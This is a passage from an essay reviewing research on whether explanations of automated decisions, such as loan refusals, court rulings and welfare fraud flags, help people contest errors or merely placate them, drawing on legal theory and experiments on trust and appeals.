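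Babic and Cohen limit their argument to LIME and closely related methods, so it doesn't support a general claim that post-hoc explanations are false. Counterfactual explanations mostly avoid this criticism because they come from rerunning the original model, which requires no approximation.

### Human reasons also come afterwards

Zerilli and colleagues' complaint about a double standard has some force here, because judges also often reach a conclusion and then look for reasons, and they may not know what led them to it.

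Two scholars discussed by Babic and Cohen go further and question whether sincerity matters much. Mathilde Cohen distinguishes the reason that moved a decision-maker from a reason that justifies the decision, and argues that the law usually requires only the second. Gillian Hadfield similarly argues that a bank using automated lending may cite an applicant's income if it really is too low, even if the bank cannot tell whether income decided the model's output.

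Babic and Cohen think this overlooks what people use reasons for. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower that the gap between them had grown too wide. Both are good reasons to slow down, but the next time they meet cloud, the follower will not expect the leader to slow down, and they may collide. Anna is in a similar position if a letter leads her to raise her income when her debt was what mattered.

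Acceptable reasons can also hide unacceptable ones. In another of their examples, a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, a legitimate consideration that she never applies to white defendants. Each ruling looks sound by itself, so the discrimination appears only when somebody compares the rulings.

Babic and Cohen answer the double-standard objection with the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. People can't reliably report their own motives, so the law has to settle for reasons that would justify the decision. But a company building an AI system can choose a model simple enough to read, such as the bank's points formula, so that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the result. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did at the imaginary law school, and Babic and Cohen would not require it everywhere. They tentatively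 support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

The double-standard argument shows that an explanation can have value even if it was produced after the decision. It is a weaker objection to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, whose case doesn't depend on explanations being sincere. A judge who rationalises still has to give reasons that will survive an appeal, and lawyers can quote those reasons to her in the next case. The bank's letter doesn't commit it to anything, so it could retrain its model next month, and Anna might find that the criteria had changed after she paid off her £2,000.

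Institutions could remedy part of this. A bank could promise a loan to any rejected applicant who makes the change named in her letter within six months, provided nothing else in her circumstances has got worse. The explanation would then bind the bank roughly as a court's reasons bind the court, and the bank's engineers would have to think harder about which counterfactuals they were prepared to honour.

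### Seeing without the power to act

An explanation can be accurate and sincere without being useful to anyone. In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. They feared that searching it for a right to explanation might be "at best distracting" and at worst encourage a "transparency fallacy", which they define in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) as an illusion of remedy that takes the place of a substantive one.

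They think useful information about an algorithm's logic is easier to produce than most people assume. Their objection is to how much work remains for the person who receives it. Anna has to read the letter, suspect a mistake, find the office that can correct it and keep going if the bank ignores her. A 2017 version of *Enslaving the Algorithm* warns that individual rights can place an unreasonable burden on the average person, and calls for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. It still gives individual rights "a firm place in the toolbox".

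In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), a critique of transparency as an ideal, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing into a system is different from being able to govern it. They add that if people learn about a harmful practice but cannot stop it, the knowledge may only make them cynical.

This objection is strong only when people get an explanation without a right of appeal. A right of appeal is not much use without an explanation either. If Anna could demand a review but had no idea why the bank had refused her, she would hardly know what to ask the reviewer to look at.

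Stamboliev (2023) thinks, in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, that the emphasis on explanation also changes what people argue about. Her main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud. The system treated foreigners and people with dual nationality as greater risks, and officials demanded repayments that many parents could not contest. Families fell into poverty, and the government eventually resigned.

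After such scandals, experts tend to call for more transparent algorithms. Stamboliev objects that this treats the problem as a technical fault that engineers can fix, and leaves out why officials wanted the system, who benefited from it and who got to decide. She notes that the government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud, which no feature attribution would have shown. She also complains that researchers write explanations largely for experts, which leaves the people affected as dependent as before. She calls this "depoliticising" transparency, and would rather give citizens a say when governments adopt such systems.

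Stamboliev concedes that explanations might have helped officials stop the Dutch system sooner. She doubts they would have done much for the parents, though she admits she is speculating. This seems too pessimistic. A mother who learned that her second nationality had raised her risk score would have had a clearly political grievance and something specific to show a lawyer or a newspaper. That would have started the argument Stamboliev wants people to have, but only if the explanation had been accurate about the role of nationality, which the tax authority had little reason to disclose.

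### Intention, effect and crowding out

The charge that explanations "placate" people can mean that institutions intend them to, that they have this effect, or that they take the place of stronger remedies. Critics often move between these claims, but any one could be true without the others. For example, an agency may lull people without meaning to by sending a clear and friendly letter, or try to placate them with a letter that irritates them into complaining more. Each claim also needs different evidence.

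| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions intend to placate people | Internal records show staff choosing the wording that reduces complaints, knowing that it hides errors | Staff judge the letters by how many wrong decisions they bring to light |
| Explanations do placate people | People who receive explanations accept more wrong decisions than people who don't | Explanations make people more likely to challenge wrong decisions |
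| Explanations crowd out stronger remedies | Audits, inspections or legal aid shrink after a duty to explain arrives, and do not shrink in similar places without one | Explanations supply auditors and lawyers with cases they would have missed |

The evidence on intention is mostly indirect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues rely on a 2017 survey by Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach, which covered hundreds of papers on explanations in systems that advise or recommend. It found that interest in explaining how a system works had levelled off or fallen, while interest in raising users' confidence and persuading them to "try or buy" had grown sharply. The survey suggests what researchers were trying to achieve, but it is old, and much of the work concerned recommendations rather than decisions about loans or benefits, so it reveals little about what banks and agencies want. A wish for trust is also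 not always suspect, since it is shared by people who want to make decisions easier to contest, such as Wachter and colleagues.

Lima and colleagues show that companies have a motive to shift blame, but not that they do it. A designer can also mislead people by accident. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite work by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl on "explainability pitfalls", in which merely choosing one kind of explanation over another steers users in a direction nobody planned.

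Researchers can't establish the effect just by asking people whether they trust a system. Suppose complaints to Anna's bank fall by a third after it starts sending explanations. Applicants who were wrongly refused may have given up, or applicants who were correctly refused may now see that they have no case. The complaint figures would be the same either way, so an experiment has to include decisions that the researchers know to be wrong and measure whether people accept or challenge those decisions.

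Crowding out is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, since it concerns laws and inspections that never happened. Lima and colleagues fear that companies will adopt explanations voluntarily to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. To test this, someone would have to trace what companies told lawmakers and what the lawmakers then dropped. European legislators, at least, did not have to choose between explanations and other safeguards, since several of the tools that Edwards and Veale prefer, including impact assessments and certification, come from the same regulation in which others were looking for a right to explanation. If explanations displace those tools, it probably happens later, when a regulator with a small staff has to choose between handling complaints about unclear letters and inspecting the models behind those letters.

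## The case for justifying the system instead of explaining the decision

Some people accept much of this criticism but still want institutions to give reasons. They want a bank or an agency to defend its whole way of deciding, including what the system is for, what mistakes it makes and who suffers from them. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes this case about governments. She begins by asking who gains power when officials explain an algorithm's decisions.

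### Power to and power over

Pamuk distinguishes a person's power to reach her goals from the power other people have over her. A correct counterfactual explanation increases her power to reach a goal. But she can't tell how reliable the procedure was or why the suggested change matters, so she has to take the advice on authority. If she badly needs the result, she will probably follow the advice, and whoever chose the counterfactual will have changed how she lives.

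Most software returns only a few of the possible counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose. Officials who pick the one they think best for the person affected are being paternalistic. If they let the software pick the smallest change, nobody has considered that person's interests. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued that people can gain real power by submitting to a leader, which he called "empowering subjection". Pamuk agrees, but adds that "empowering subjection is still subjection".

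Pamuk's main example is child protection, where some American agencies use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. She imagines parents receiving instructions from such a system on what they must do to keep their child. The instructions might include turning up on time for appointments, but also getting psychiatric treatment, stopping drinking or moving house. Parents could hardly refuse, even if they saw no connection between the advice and their child's safety. These agencies deal disproportionately with poor families, so Pamuk thinks the advice would amount to social control of the poor.

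A social worker can make the same demands, but parents can argue with a social worker and are more likely to find that the demands make sense. Pamuk also thinks that parents who follow the software's advice make the model more accurate and therefore harder to reform. This is doubtful, because if a family moves to escape a postcode the model penalises, and the child is no safer in the new home, the score improves without any change in the risk.

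Withholding the advice from parents would not make them freer, since the agency could still take their child. Pamuk accepts that counterfactuals give people more options but, like Selbst and Barocas, objects that these explanations leave the system's terms unchallenged.

### Openness that only experts can use

A government could instead publish the model's design and the influence of each input. Pamuk thinks this gives ordinary people more information than they can absorb, without telling them enough to interpret it. Someone has to explain it to them, and officials often don't understand their own systems, so they hire experts, frequently from the companies that built the systems. The experts then decide what counts as bias and which findings to pass on, and the public has no established way to hold them to account.

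Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has been unusually open about the software that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It published information about the data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Experts still disagreed about the results. The designers reported that the tool had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, and found that staff had reduced those disparities by distrusting the predictions. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum accessible to the affected families. Without the county's openness, though, the critics would have had much less evidence, and she concedes that transparency is better than secrecy.

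### What a system-level justification contains

Pamuk lists five things that an institution could justify. For Anna's bank, they would raise these questions:

| What the bank could justify | Question |
|---|---|
| The individual decision | Why was it right to refuse Anna? |
| The rule | Why does a missed payment cost six points? |
| The target | Why does the system aim to predict default, and not hardship? |
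| The training | What data did the developers use, and how often is the model wrong? |
| The effects on society | Which groups now get fewer loans? |

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure deal with the decision and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to focus instead on the system's target, training and effects, and calls the result a system-level justification. The public must be able to understand it, and it must appeal to values as well as facts. People can then judge what a system is for and who loses by it, even if nobody can intuitively understand how its inputs relate to its outputs.

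She also disagrees with Lazar about standards. She thinks checking that a system follows proper procedures is enough when the system merely applies existing law. But machine learning creates new winners and losers, as a new budget does, so officials should answer to citizens by whatever standards the citizens choose. She points out that the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 met Lazar's criteria, but the public condemned it as unfair.

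Pamuk applies all this to a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under the policy, an AI tool searches foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and officials revoke the visas of those it identifies. Students given a counterfactual would learn which phrases to avoid, and so learn to censor themselves. A list of heavily weighted phrases might suggest bias without settling whether there was any. To justify the system as a whole, officials would have to say how they defined "terrorist", whose posts they used to train the tool, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

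A bank does not act on behalf of its applicants as a government acts on behalf of citizens, so Pamuk's argument doesn't transfer directly to Anna. But a legislature could require banks to publish something similar, and Anna might then receive this:

> We refuse applicants who score below 60. Last year we refused 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, and we estimate that 2,400 of them would have repaid. With a cutoff of 55, we would have lent to 1,000 more people, but about 150 of them would have defaulted and we would have had to charge every borrower more. We refuse applicants under 30 twice as often as older ones, mainly because they have spent less time in their jobs.

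Anna could ask why the bank turns away 850 people who would repay in order to avoid 150 who wouldn't. None of the four explanations of her refusal would have let her ask that. But she would learn nothing about the false entry on her file.

### Reasons for a single refusal

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) also prefers justification, but wants the bank to justify each refusal to the customer. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a bank can comply with the law by sending them even if customers can't use them. They can also confuse people, for example when income carries half the weight across all applicants but credit history decided a particular case.

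Górski accepts that judges need not report what went on in their heads. But a Polish court that relies on an expert witness can't just say that the expert decided the case, and he thinks a bank that relies on a credit score to refuse credit shouldn't just cite the score either. The bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. He reads the European Union's consumer credit rules as already requiring this.

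Anna's letter would therefore state that her file shows a missed payment, and explain why the bank treats missed payments as a warning and how it used her score. She would spot the mistake, and she would also have the bank's reasoning to challenge. Górski suggests that language models, supported by expert-written rules, could draft such letters from the case file and the output of explanation software. The bank would still depend on the technical explanation, because the letter has to identify the facts that counted against Anna. If that explanation were unfaithful, the justification would probably be wrong too, as well as more persuasive than the explanation alone.

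Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that anyone should automate justifications, which they think require human moral reasoning. Like Mathilde Cohen, they distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which justify the act. They think LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but can't. The people responsible for a system can still offer normative ones.

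They also deny that people need to understand a system to trust it. Scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol works, but patients trust it because of trials and regulators. Understanding a system can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm for managing a queue for kidneys, which is fair except that it marks patients down by a tenth if they drive a red sports car.

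Babic and colleagues call an algorithm justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. Suppose that 50 young, healthy Black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health need kidneys, and an algorithm puts all the white patients first. That order would be hard to justify. If a coin toss had produced it, somebody could at least defend the procedure, although Babic and colleagues think chance is normally the wrong way to allocate scarce organs. They think the setting determines how much weight to give the process and how much to give the outcome. They would require justifications for sensitive decisions about scarce resources. For less serious decisions, they suggest letting people apply for a justification, much as they would appeal to a higher court.

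This is in tension with what two of them, Babic and Cohen, argued in 2023. They used the example of two pilots to show that a good reason can mislead people if it was not the real one. If a bank owes Anna only normative reasons, it could truthfully tell her that her debts were high even though her postcode had determined the decision. The 2026 reply is that a justification isn't meant to reveal what caused the model's output. Giving one is therefore honest, but Anna still wouldn't know what to change. Looking at the distribution of outcomes, as Babic and colleagues recommend, could reveal the effect of postcodes, but only to someone with access to many decisions.

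### Leaving the checking to auditors

Most people have no such access, and in *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) think it is unreasonable to expect the public to check AI systems at all. People are subject to far more of these systems than they could examine, often without knowing it. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people trust complex institutions when they can see that there are rules and that somebody enforces them. They therefore want developers to document their data, tests and intended uses for independent auditors who can impose sanctions. The auditors would need agreed measures of qualities such as fairness, and a record of past rulings that works like case law.

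They give explanations no direct role in winning public trust. They suggest that explaining a model's workings to the public could even reduce trust, by implying that individuals have to check the model themselves. This prediction comes from theory, and they did not test it. They still want people to be able to challenge AI systems, and expect lawsuits to help develop the rules.

Under this model, Anna would receive the refusal, the name of the regulator and perhaps a certificate showing that the system had passed an audit, while the auditor would get the explanation. This has advantages, because an auditor could compare 1,000 missed payments on the bank's files with the original lenders' records and discover that 20 belonged to other people. But unless Anna's file was in the sample, the auditor would not find her error, and she would have no reason to suspect one.

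Pamuk's warning about unaccountable experts applies here too, though less strongly, because legislators can summon a public regulator and change its powers, which they can't easily do with a contractor. Legislators would still have to decide what the auditors should count as fair.

### Models simple enough to read

Several of these proposals assume that nobody can read the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that, for many important decisions, institutions should use a model that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a model everywhere could replace it. Any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does.

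Her best-known example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, with three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or if the person has more than three. Otherwise they predict no arrest. The algorithm looks for the list of rules that minimises this quantity:

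share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only when that reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The resulting list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data and is easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake about 73% of the time.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin explains why simple models often do so well. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a small decision tree, or a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that risk can fall with age and then level off. When outcomes are partly random, as loan repayments are, many different models predict them about equally well. If these models are numerous and varied enough, and simple formulas can come close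 to complicated ones, some of the models are likely to be simple. The argument doesn't extend to recognising images or processing language, where the right answer is seldom random and enormous neural networks do best.

Recent results on lending are less favourable to the simplest models. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. Large neural networks that other developers had trained on many tables of data, much of it artificial, performed best. In one experiment, where 15% of borrowers defaulted, the leading network, TabPFN-3, rated the defaulter as riskier in 78.3% of random pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid. The figure was 77.0% for CatBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees, and 71.6% for logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards.

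Rudin would not see this as a refutation, because she considers plain linear models too simple for most problems. Baesens and colleagues cite several newer readable methods that often lose little accuracy. Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate almost exactly, while TabPFN-3 underestimated it on all 14 datasets. But a bank that uses a traditional scorecard may be giving up noticeable accuracy, and building a better model that is still readable takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

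Rudin's 2018 paper suggests two possible laws. One would ban institutions from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker law would require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that outsiders could judge whether the opacity was justified.

Under the stricter law, Anna's bank would keep its points formula and could send her a copy. She could work out her score as 64 + 15 + 7 − 24 − 6 = 56, and see that without the missed payment she would have had 62. Unlike the feature attribution, the formula shows all six points that the entry took off, enough to lose her the loan. She would still need the bank to tell her why a missed payment should take off six points. Readable models can also show patterns that "defy financial intuition" once they allow inputs to interact, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability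 for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns.

### Wronged individuals, scattered publics and good publicity

Even if Anna's bank has justified its cutoff honestly, passed its audit and kept accurate records for 99% of its customers, about 100 of every 10,000 applicants will have a false record and a legitimate complaint. Anna can't learn whether she is one of them from what the bank says about the system as a whole, and Taylor's focus on outcomes has the same problem. Pamuk presents political scrutiny as a supplement to court challenges, but Anna would need to know something about her own case to bring one.

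Pamuk admits that her proposal also depends on an engaged public, effective ways to punish officials and a political culture in which accountability usually works. Refused borrowers seldom know one another, and few would read a bank's annual statement, so consumer groups and journalists would have to do most of the scrutiny. Even an engaged public may not help an unpopular minority. The foreign students in Pamuk's own example cannot vote, and a majority of citizens might be content with the policy. Babic and colleagues insist that majority approval does not make a practice right, citing slavery as an example. Pamuk leaves the standards to politics, so on her account the students would have to rely mainly on the courts.

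Justifications can also be public relations. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that an institution might use one as "a sort of opiate for the masses", and Knowles and Richards worry that companies could use documentation to whitewash AI. In one way, justifications are easier to abuse than explanations. Anybody with access to the model can check a bank's claim that Anna's missed payment lowered her score by six points, but no evidence could disprove a claim that the bank "balances access to credit with responsible lending". The invented statement about the cutoff of 60 is more useful because an auditor could contradict its figures, but a bank that wrote its own justification could leave them out.

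## Whether explanations win acceptance for wrong decisions as well as right ones

If explanations empower people, they should make people more willing to accept right decisions and less willing to accept wrong ones, whereas if they pacify people, acceptance of both should rise. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to compare people who did and did not receive an explanation, separately for decisions known to be right and decisions known to be wrong.

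Averages are not enough. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 40% of each group appeal when the bank gives no reasons. Explanations could cut the number of appeals by a quarter in two very different ways:

| | Appeals from 900 people rightly refused | Appeals from 100 people wrongly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people judge | 225 | 75 | 300 |
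| Explanation that pacifies | 270 | 30 | 300 |

The bank would count 300 appeals either way, but the number of wrongly refused people who appeal would nearly double in one case and fall by a quarter in the other. Real results could also lie in between, with acceptance rising for both kinds of decision but more for the sound ones. Such explanations would be informative, but some people would still not make an appeal that they should have won.

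The answer will depend partly on which explanation the researchers pick. Anna's feature attribution mentions the missed payment, so it could turn her against the refusal, but the counterfactual about her debts could not.

Experiments often vary whether a decision is favourable but not whether it is correct. Pfeuffer tested how 929 people reacted to AI systems that allocate resources, using favourable and unfavourable outcomes and three levels of transparency. Whether the outcome was favourable predicted people's ratings of fairness, trust and acceptance better than any other factor. People seem to rate a system as fairer when it gives them what they want, which is a reason for caution about fairness ratings in general. The finding can't show whether transparency helps people spot errors.

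Sometimes it is good for people to accept an unfavourable decision. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, showed participants other people's experiences of a policy issue alongside predicted support for the policy. Among 181 people, this raised the perceived legitimacy of decisions that all went against their own preferences. Losing a political argument is not an error that needs correcting, and democracies depend on losers accepting it. Anna's bank cannot reasonably expect the same acceptance from her, because its refusal was an error.

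### An imagined court ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told some participants how the AI worked (a process explanation), told others how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and gave the rest no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, the emotional kind, averaged 2.72 without an explanation and 3.60 with one.

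These effects are large, and a court that wanted fewer appeals would find them attractive. But the press release describes groups that differed only in the explanation they received, and mentions no comparison between sound and unsound rulings. The figures therefore do not distinguish appeals that would have been needless from those that could have corrected an injustice.

The small gap between the two explanations' effects suggests, though, that people may not have been using them to look for mistakes in their own cases. A process explanation describes the AI in general, so a litigant can learn very little from it about whether her own ruling was right. It still produced a drop of 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the explanation of the outcome.

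This also has an innocent reading. Someone who learns that a tool works in a sensible way has some reason to think any particular result is sound, just as a patient has some reason to trust a test after a doctor explains how it works. How good that reason is depends on the tool, and the participants had no way to check the description. Average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every group, so the explanations did not make people docile.

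### Empty reasons and full ones

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied the content of reasons more closely. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education, and had each of them read letters giving three official decisions. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Half of the participants read letters signed by an official, while the other half read letters saying that the decision was fully automated.

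The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one group of participants read only that the authority could not offer the mother a place. A second group also read that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations. This is a placebo explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information about the case. A third group read the general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres and the distance from home. The last two groups read these criteria and a reason specific to the mother. One group read a causal explanation, that the centres she had chosen had no free places, and the other read a counterfactual one, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

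Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the procedure from 1 to 7, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to that average, compared with a letter without reasons.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
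| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The placebo result supports the critics. An agency could add the placebo sentence to every refusal, right or wrong, without reading the files, and people would rate the refusals as fairer. Henning and Langenbach themselves write that "public agencies can already profit in terms of perceived fairness" from simple reasons that are easy to automate. They also say that fairness ratings may not be the main basis for choosing which reasons to give.

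Henning and Langenbach connect their placebo letter to a 1978 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues on "placebic" information in conversation, and to a 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues on how placebic explanations affect trust in intelligent systems. Other researchers cite Eiband's work for the idea that the mere presence of an explanation can convince people, whatever it contains. German authorities are bound by law to follow regulations, so readers should have learned little from the placebo's statement that the authority does so. The statement was perhaps not completely empty, because it at least denied that the authority had acted on a whim.

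The other results in the table are more favourable to explanations. For automated decisions, a causal reason added about four times as much as an empty, placebo explanation, so people evidently respond to the content of a reason and not only to its appearance. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen had already found in 2023 that a causal explanation could make an automated official decision seem more trustworthy than no explanation. The German experiment adds the comparison with an empty one.

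The experiment doesn't show that participants can tell a good reason from a bad one, because none of them read a letter whose reason was false or indefensible. If the daycare centres had had places, the causal letter would have read the same, and participants would presumably have liked it just as much. The experiment could easily have tested this with another letter, for instance one stating that the authority had given the places to its own employees' children. Such a letter would be unlikely to score higher than one without reasons.

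The advantage of specific reasons also varied. In the university case, when an official had made the decision, participants rated letters with specific reasons no fairer than the placebo, and they preferred the placebo to the general criteria. Henning and Langenbach suspect that length was part of the problem, because the admission rules were much longer than the rules in the other two cases.

When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than the same decisions by an official. A causal reason narrowed the gap to 0.17 points. An agency that replaces its staff with software could therefore recover most of the lost goodwill by giving causal reasons in its letters, whether or not the software decides as well as the staff did.

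### A model that failed only Black men

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) uses a model that nobody should accept. Based only on race and sex, it predicts that Black men graduating from law school will fail the bar exam, which American lawyers need to pass in order to practise, and that all other graduates will pass. Its predictions are right 93.7% of the time because nearly everyone in the data passed. A model that predicted a pass for every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time.

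Eighty-three people judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on the model's origins that named a prestigious university. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything shown was true, but none of it would have helped anyone work out that the model used only race and gender. Correll and colleagues call such material "trust junk", a phrase from earlier research on data visualisation.

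People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their overreliance rate was 89.3%, against 75.3%. They also gave the model a trust score of 25.3, against 16.8 among people who saw the least. In open-ended comments, 12 of the 28 people with the sparsest display mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out how the model made its predictions, and one participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

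The direct questions about fairness gave weaker results. Correll and colleagues asked four, and on three of them (gender bias, bias in general and ethics) the groups did not differ significantly. On racial fairness, the average rating was 3.9 out of 7 with the sparsest display and 4.8 with each of the others. Each group had only 27 or 28 members, so the study could easily have missed real differences, and its estimates of the differences it found are imprecise. It provides reasonable evidence that irrelevant detail made people follow and trust a bad model more, but its evidence that the detail made the model look fairer depends mostly on the question about racial fairness.

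The study had no fair model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the same charts would have raised agreement with a good model by more, less or the same amount. This matters less to the critics' argument than it does in the Dublin study, because greater acceptance of a model like this one is bad however the charts affect acceptance of a good one.

A bigger limitation is that nothing the participants saw explained the model's output. A faithful feature attribution would have attributed the output entirely to race and gender. Correll and colleagues deliberately left that out to test the effect of accurate but irrelevant information. A fourth group that saw the attribution might well have turned against the model at once. The experiment is therefore a good argument against measuring transparency by the amount of information shown, but a much weaker argument against faithful explanations.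 Even so, an institution that preferred the charts could use them without saying anything false.

### Right and wrong outputs in one experiment

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) varied both the explanation and the accuracy of an algorithm's output. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from the algorithm. Three of the scores matched the judgement of graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

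Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how work experience, education, final grade, software skills and English had affected each score. When the score was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and might show a strong final grade counting heavily against an applicant. The researchers intended this as a clue and expected anyone who compared the chart with the CV to notice the problem.

The chart made little difference when the scores were accurate. When they were inaccurate, people who had the chart stayed closer to the score than people who didn't. Explanations therefore increased acceptance of only the wrong outputs, which is worse than the critics predicted. People still corrected the algorithm, since their ratings differed from its scores by about 27 points when it was wrong and 15 when it was right, but they corrected its errors less when they had the chart.

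One experiment can't settle the matter, and Hunsicker and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis after their original hypothesis about explanations had failed. They also tested only one type of chart, and their participants were judging other people, as a loan officer does. Someone subject to a decision knows things about themselves that a loan officer doesn't. A participant who saw a chart marking down somebody's English could only check the CV, but Anna would know straight away that she had never missed a payment. Experiments on evaluators can't show whether this advantage is enough to reverse the result.

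The study also shows that asking people only about trust can miss the effects of explanations. The charts changed how people rated applicants and made them feel that they understood the algorithm better, but hardly changed how much they said they trusted it or how competent they thought it was.

There is little evidence that explanations turn people against a bad system. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, hoped they would when they tested explanations of a predictive policing program. The program picked the area on a map where police should expect an incident, and explained its choice in text, pictures, both or not at all. Combining text and pictures raised trust among retired Dutch police officers without improving their decisions, but this is weak evidence because only 12 officers were spread over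 the four conditions. The study also tested 180 members of the public, and no type of explanation helped either group trust the program to the degree it deserved. Participants often relied on confirmation bias.

Explanations that disclose a system's faults may do better. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's trust in an AI agent was appropriate more often when the agent was explicit about possible biases in its data or algorithms than when it was open about its abilities or its decision process. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, built a chart showing an AI's ethnic bias. Forty-eight people without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with the AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart. With the chart, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex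 and ethnicity than when they decided alone.

But the improvement over the same kind of recommendations without a chart was only marginal. Daish and colleagues had also balanced the recommendations in advance and used a random number generator to set the bias shown in each chart, so participants were not discovering a real fault. And they studied the fairness of people's own decisions, not whether people would accept a biased system's decision about themselves. Still, the comparison with the bar exam study is encouraging. In that study, people who saw everything except the role of race mostly failed to notice it, while here a chart that showed ethnic bias at least did not worsen people's judgement.

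### Respect or sedation

Psychologists who study procedural justice have a more charitable account of why explanations win acceptance. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value fair procedures because these give them some control over the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that procedures also show people their standing. An authority that listens to someone or gives her reasons treats her as a person who counts. In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, people thought a decision was fairer if they were allowed to speak, even when it was too late to change anything.

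The Dublin researchers interpret their results this way. They found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Claudy may be right, but participants reported feeling respected after reading about the case, and those who had come to trust the process for some other reason might also have reported that it respected them.

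In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether applicants want safeguards because they catch mistakes or because they are a mark of respect. If applicants want safeguards to catch mistakes, they should want them more from a system that makes more mistakes. The error rate should matter less if they want safeguards as a mark of respect. The researchers gave 1,919 American job seekers eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, in whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human alternative or a bias audit, and in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

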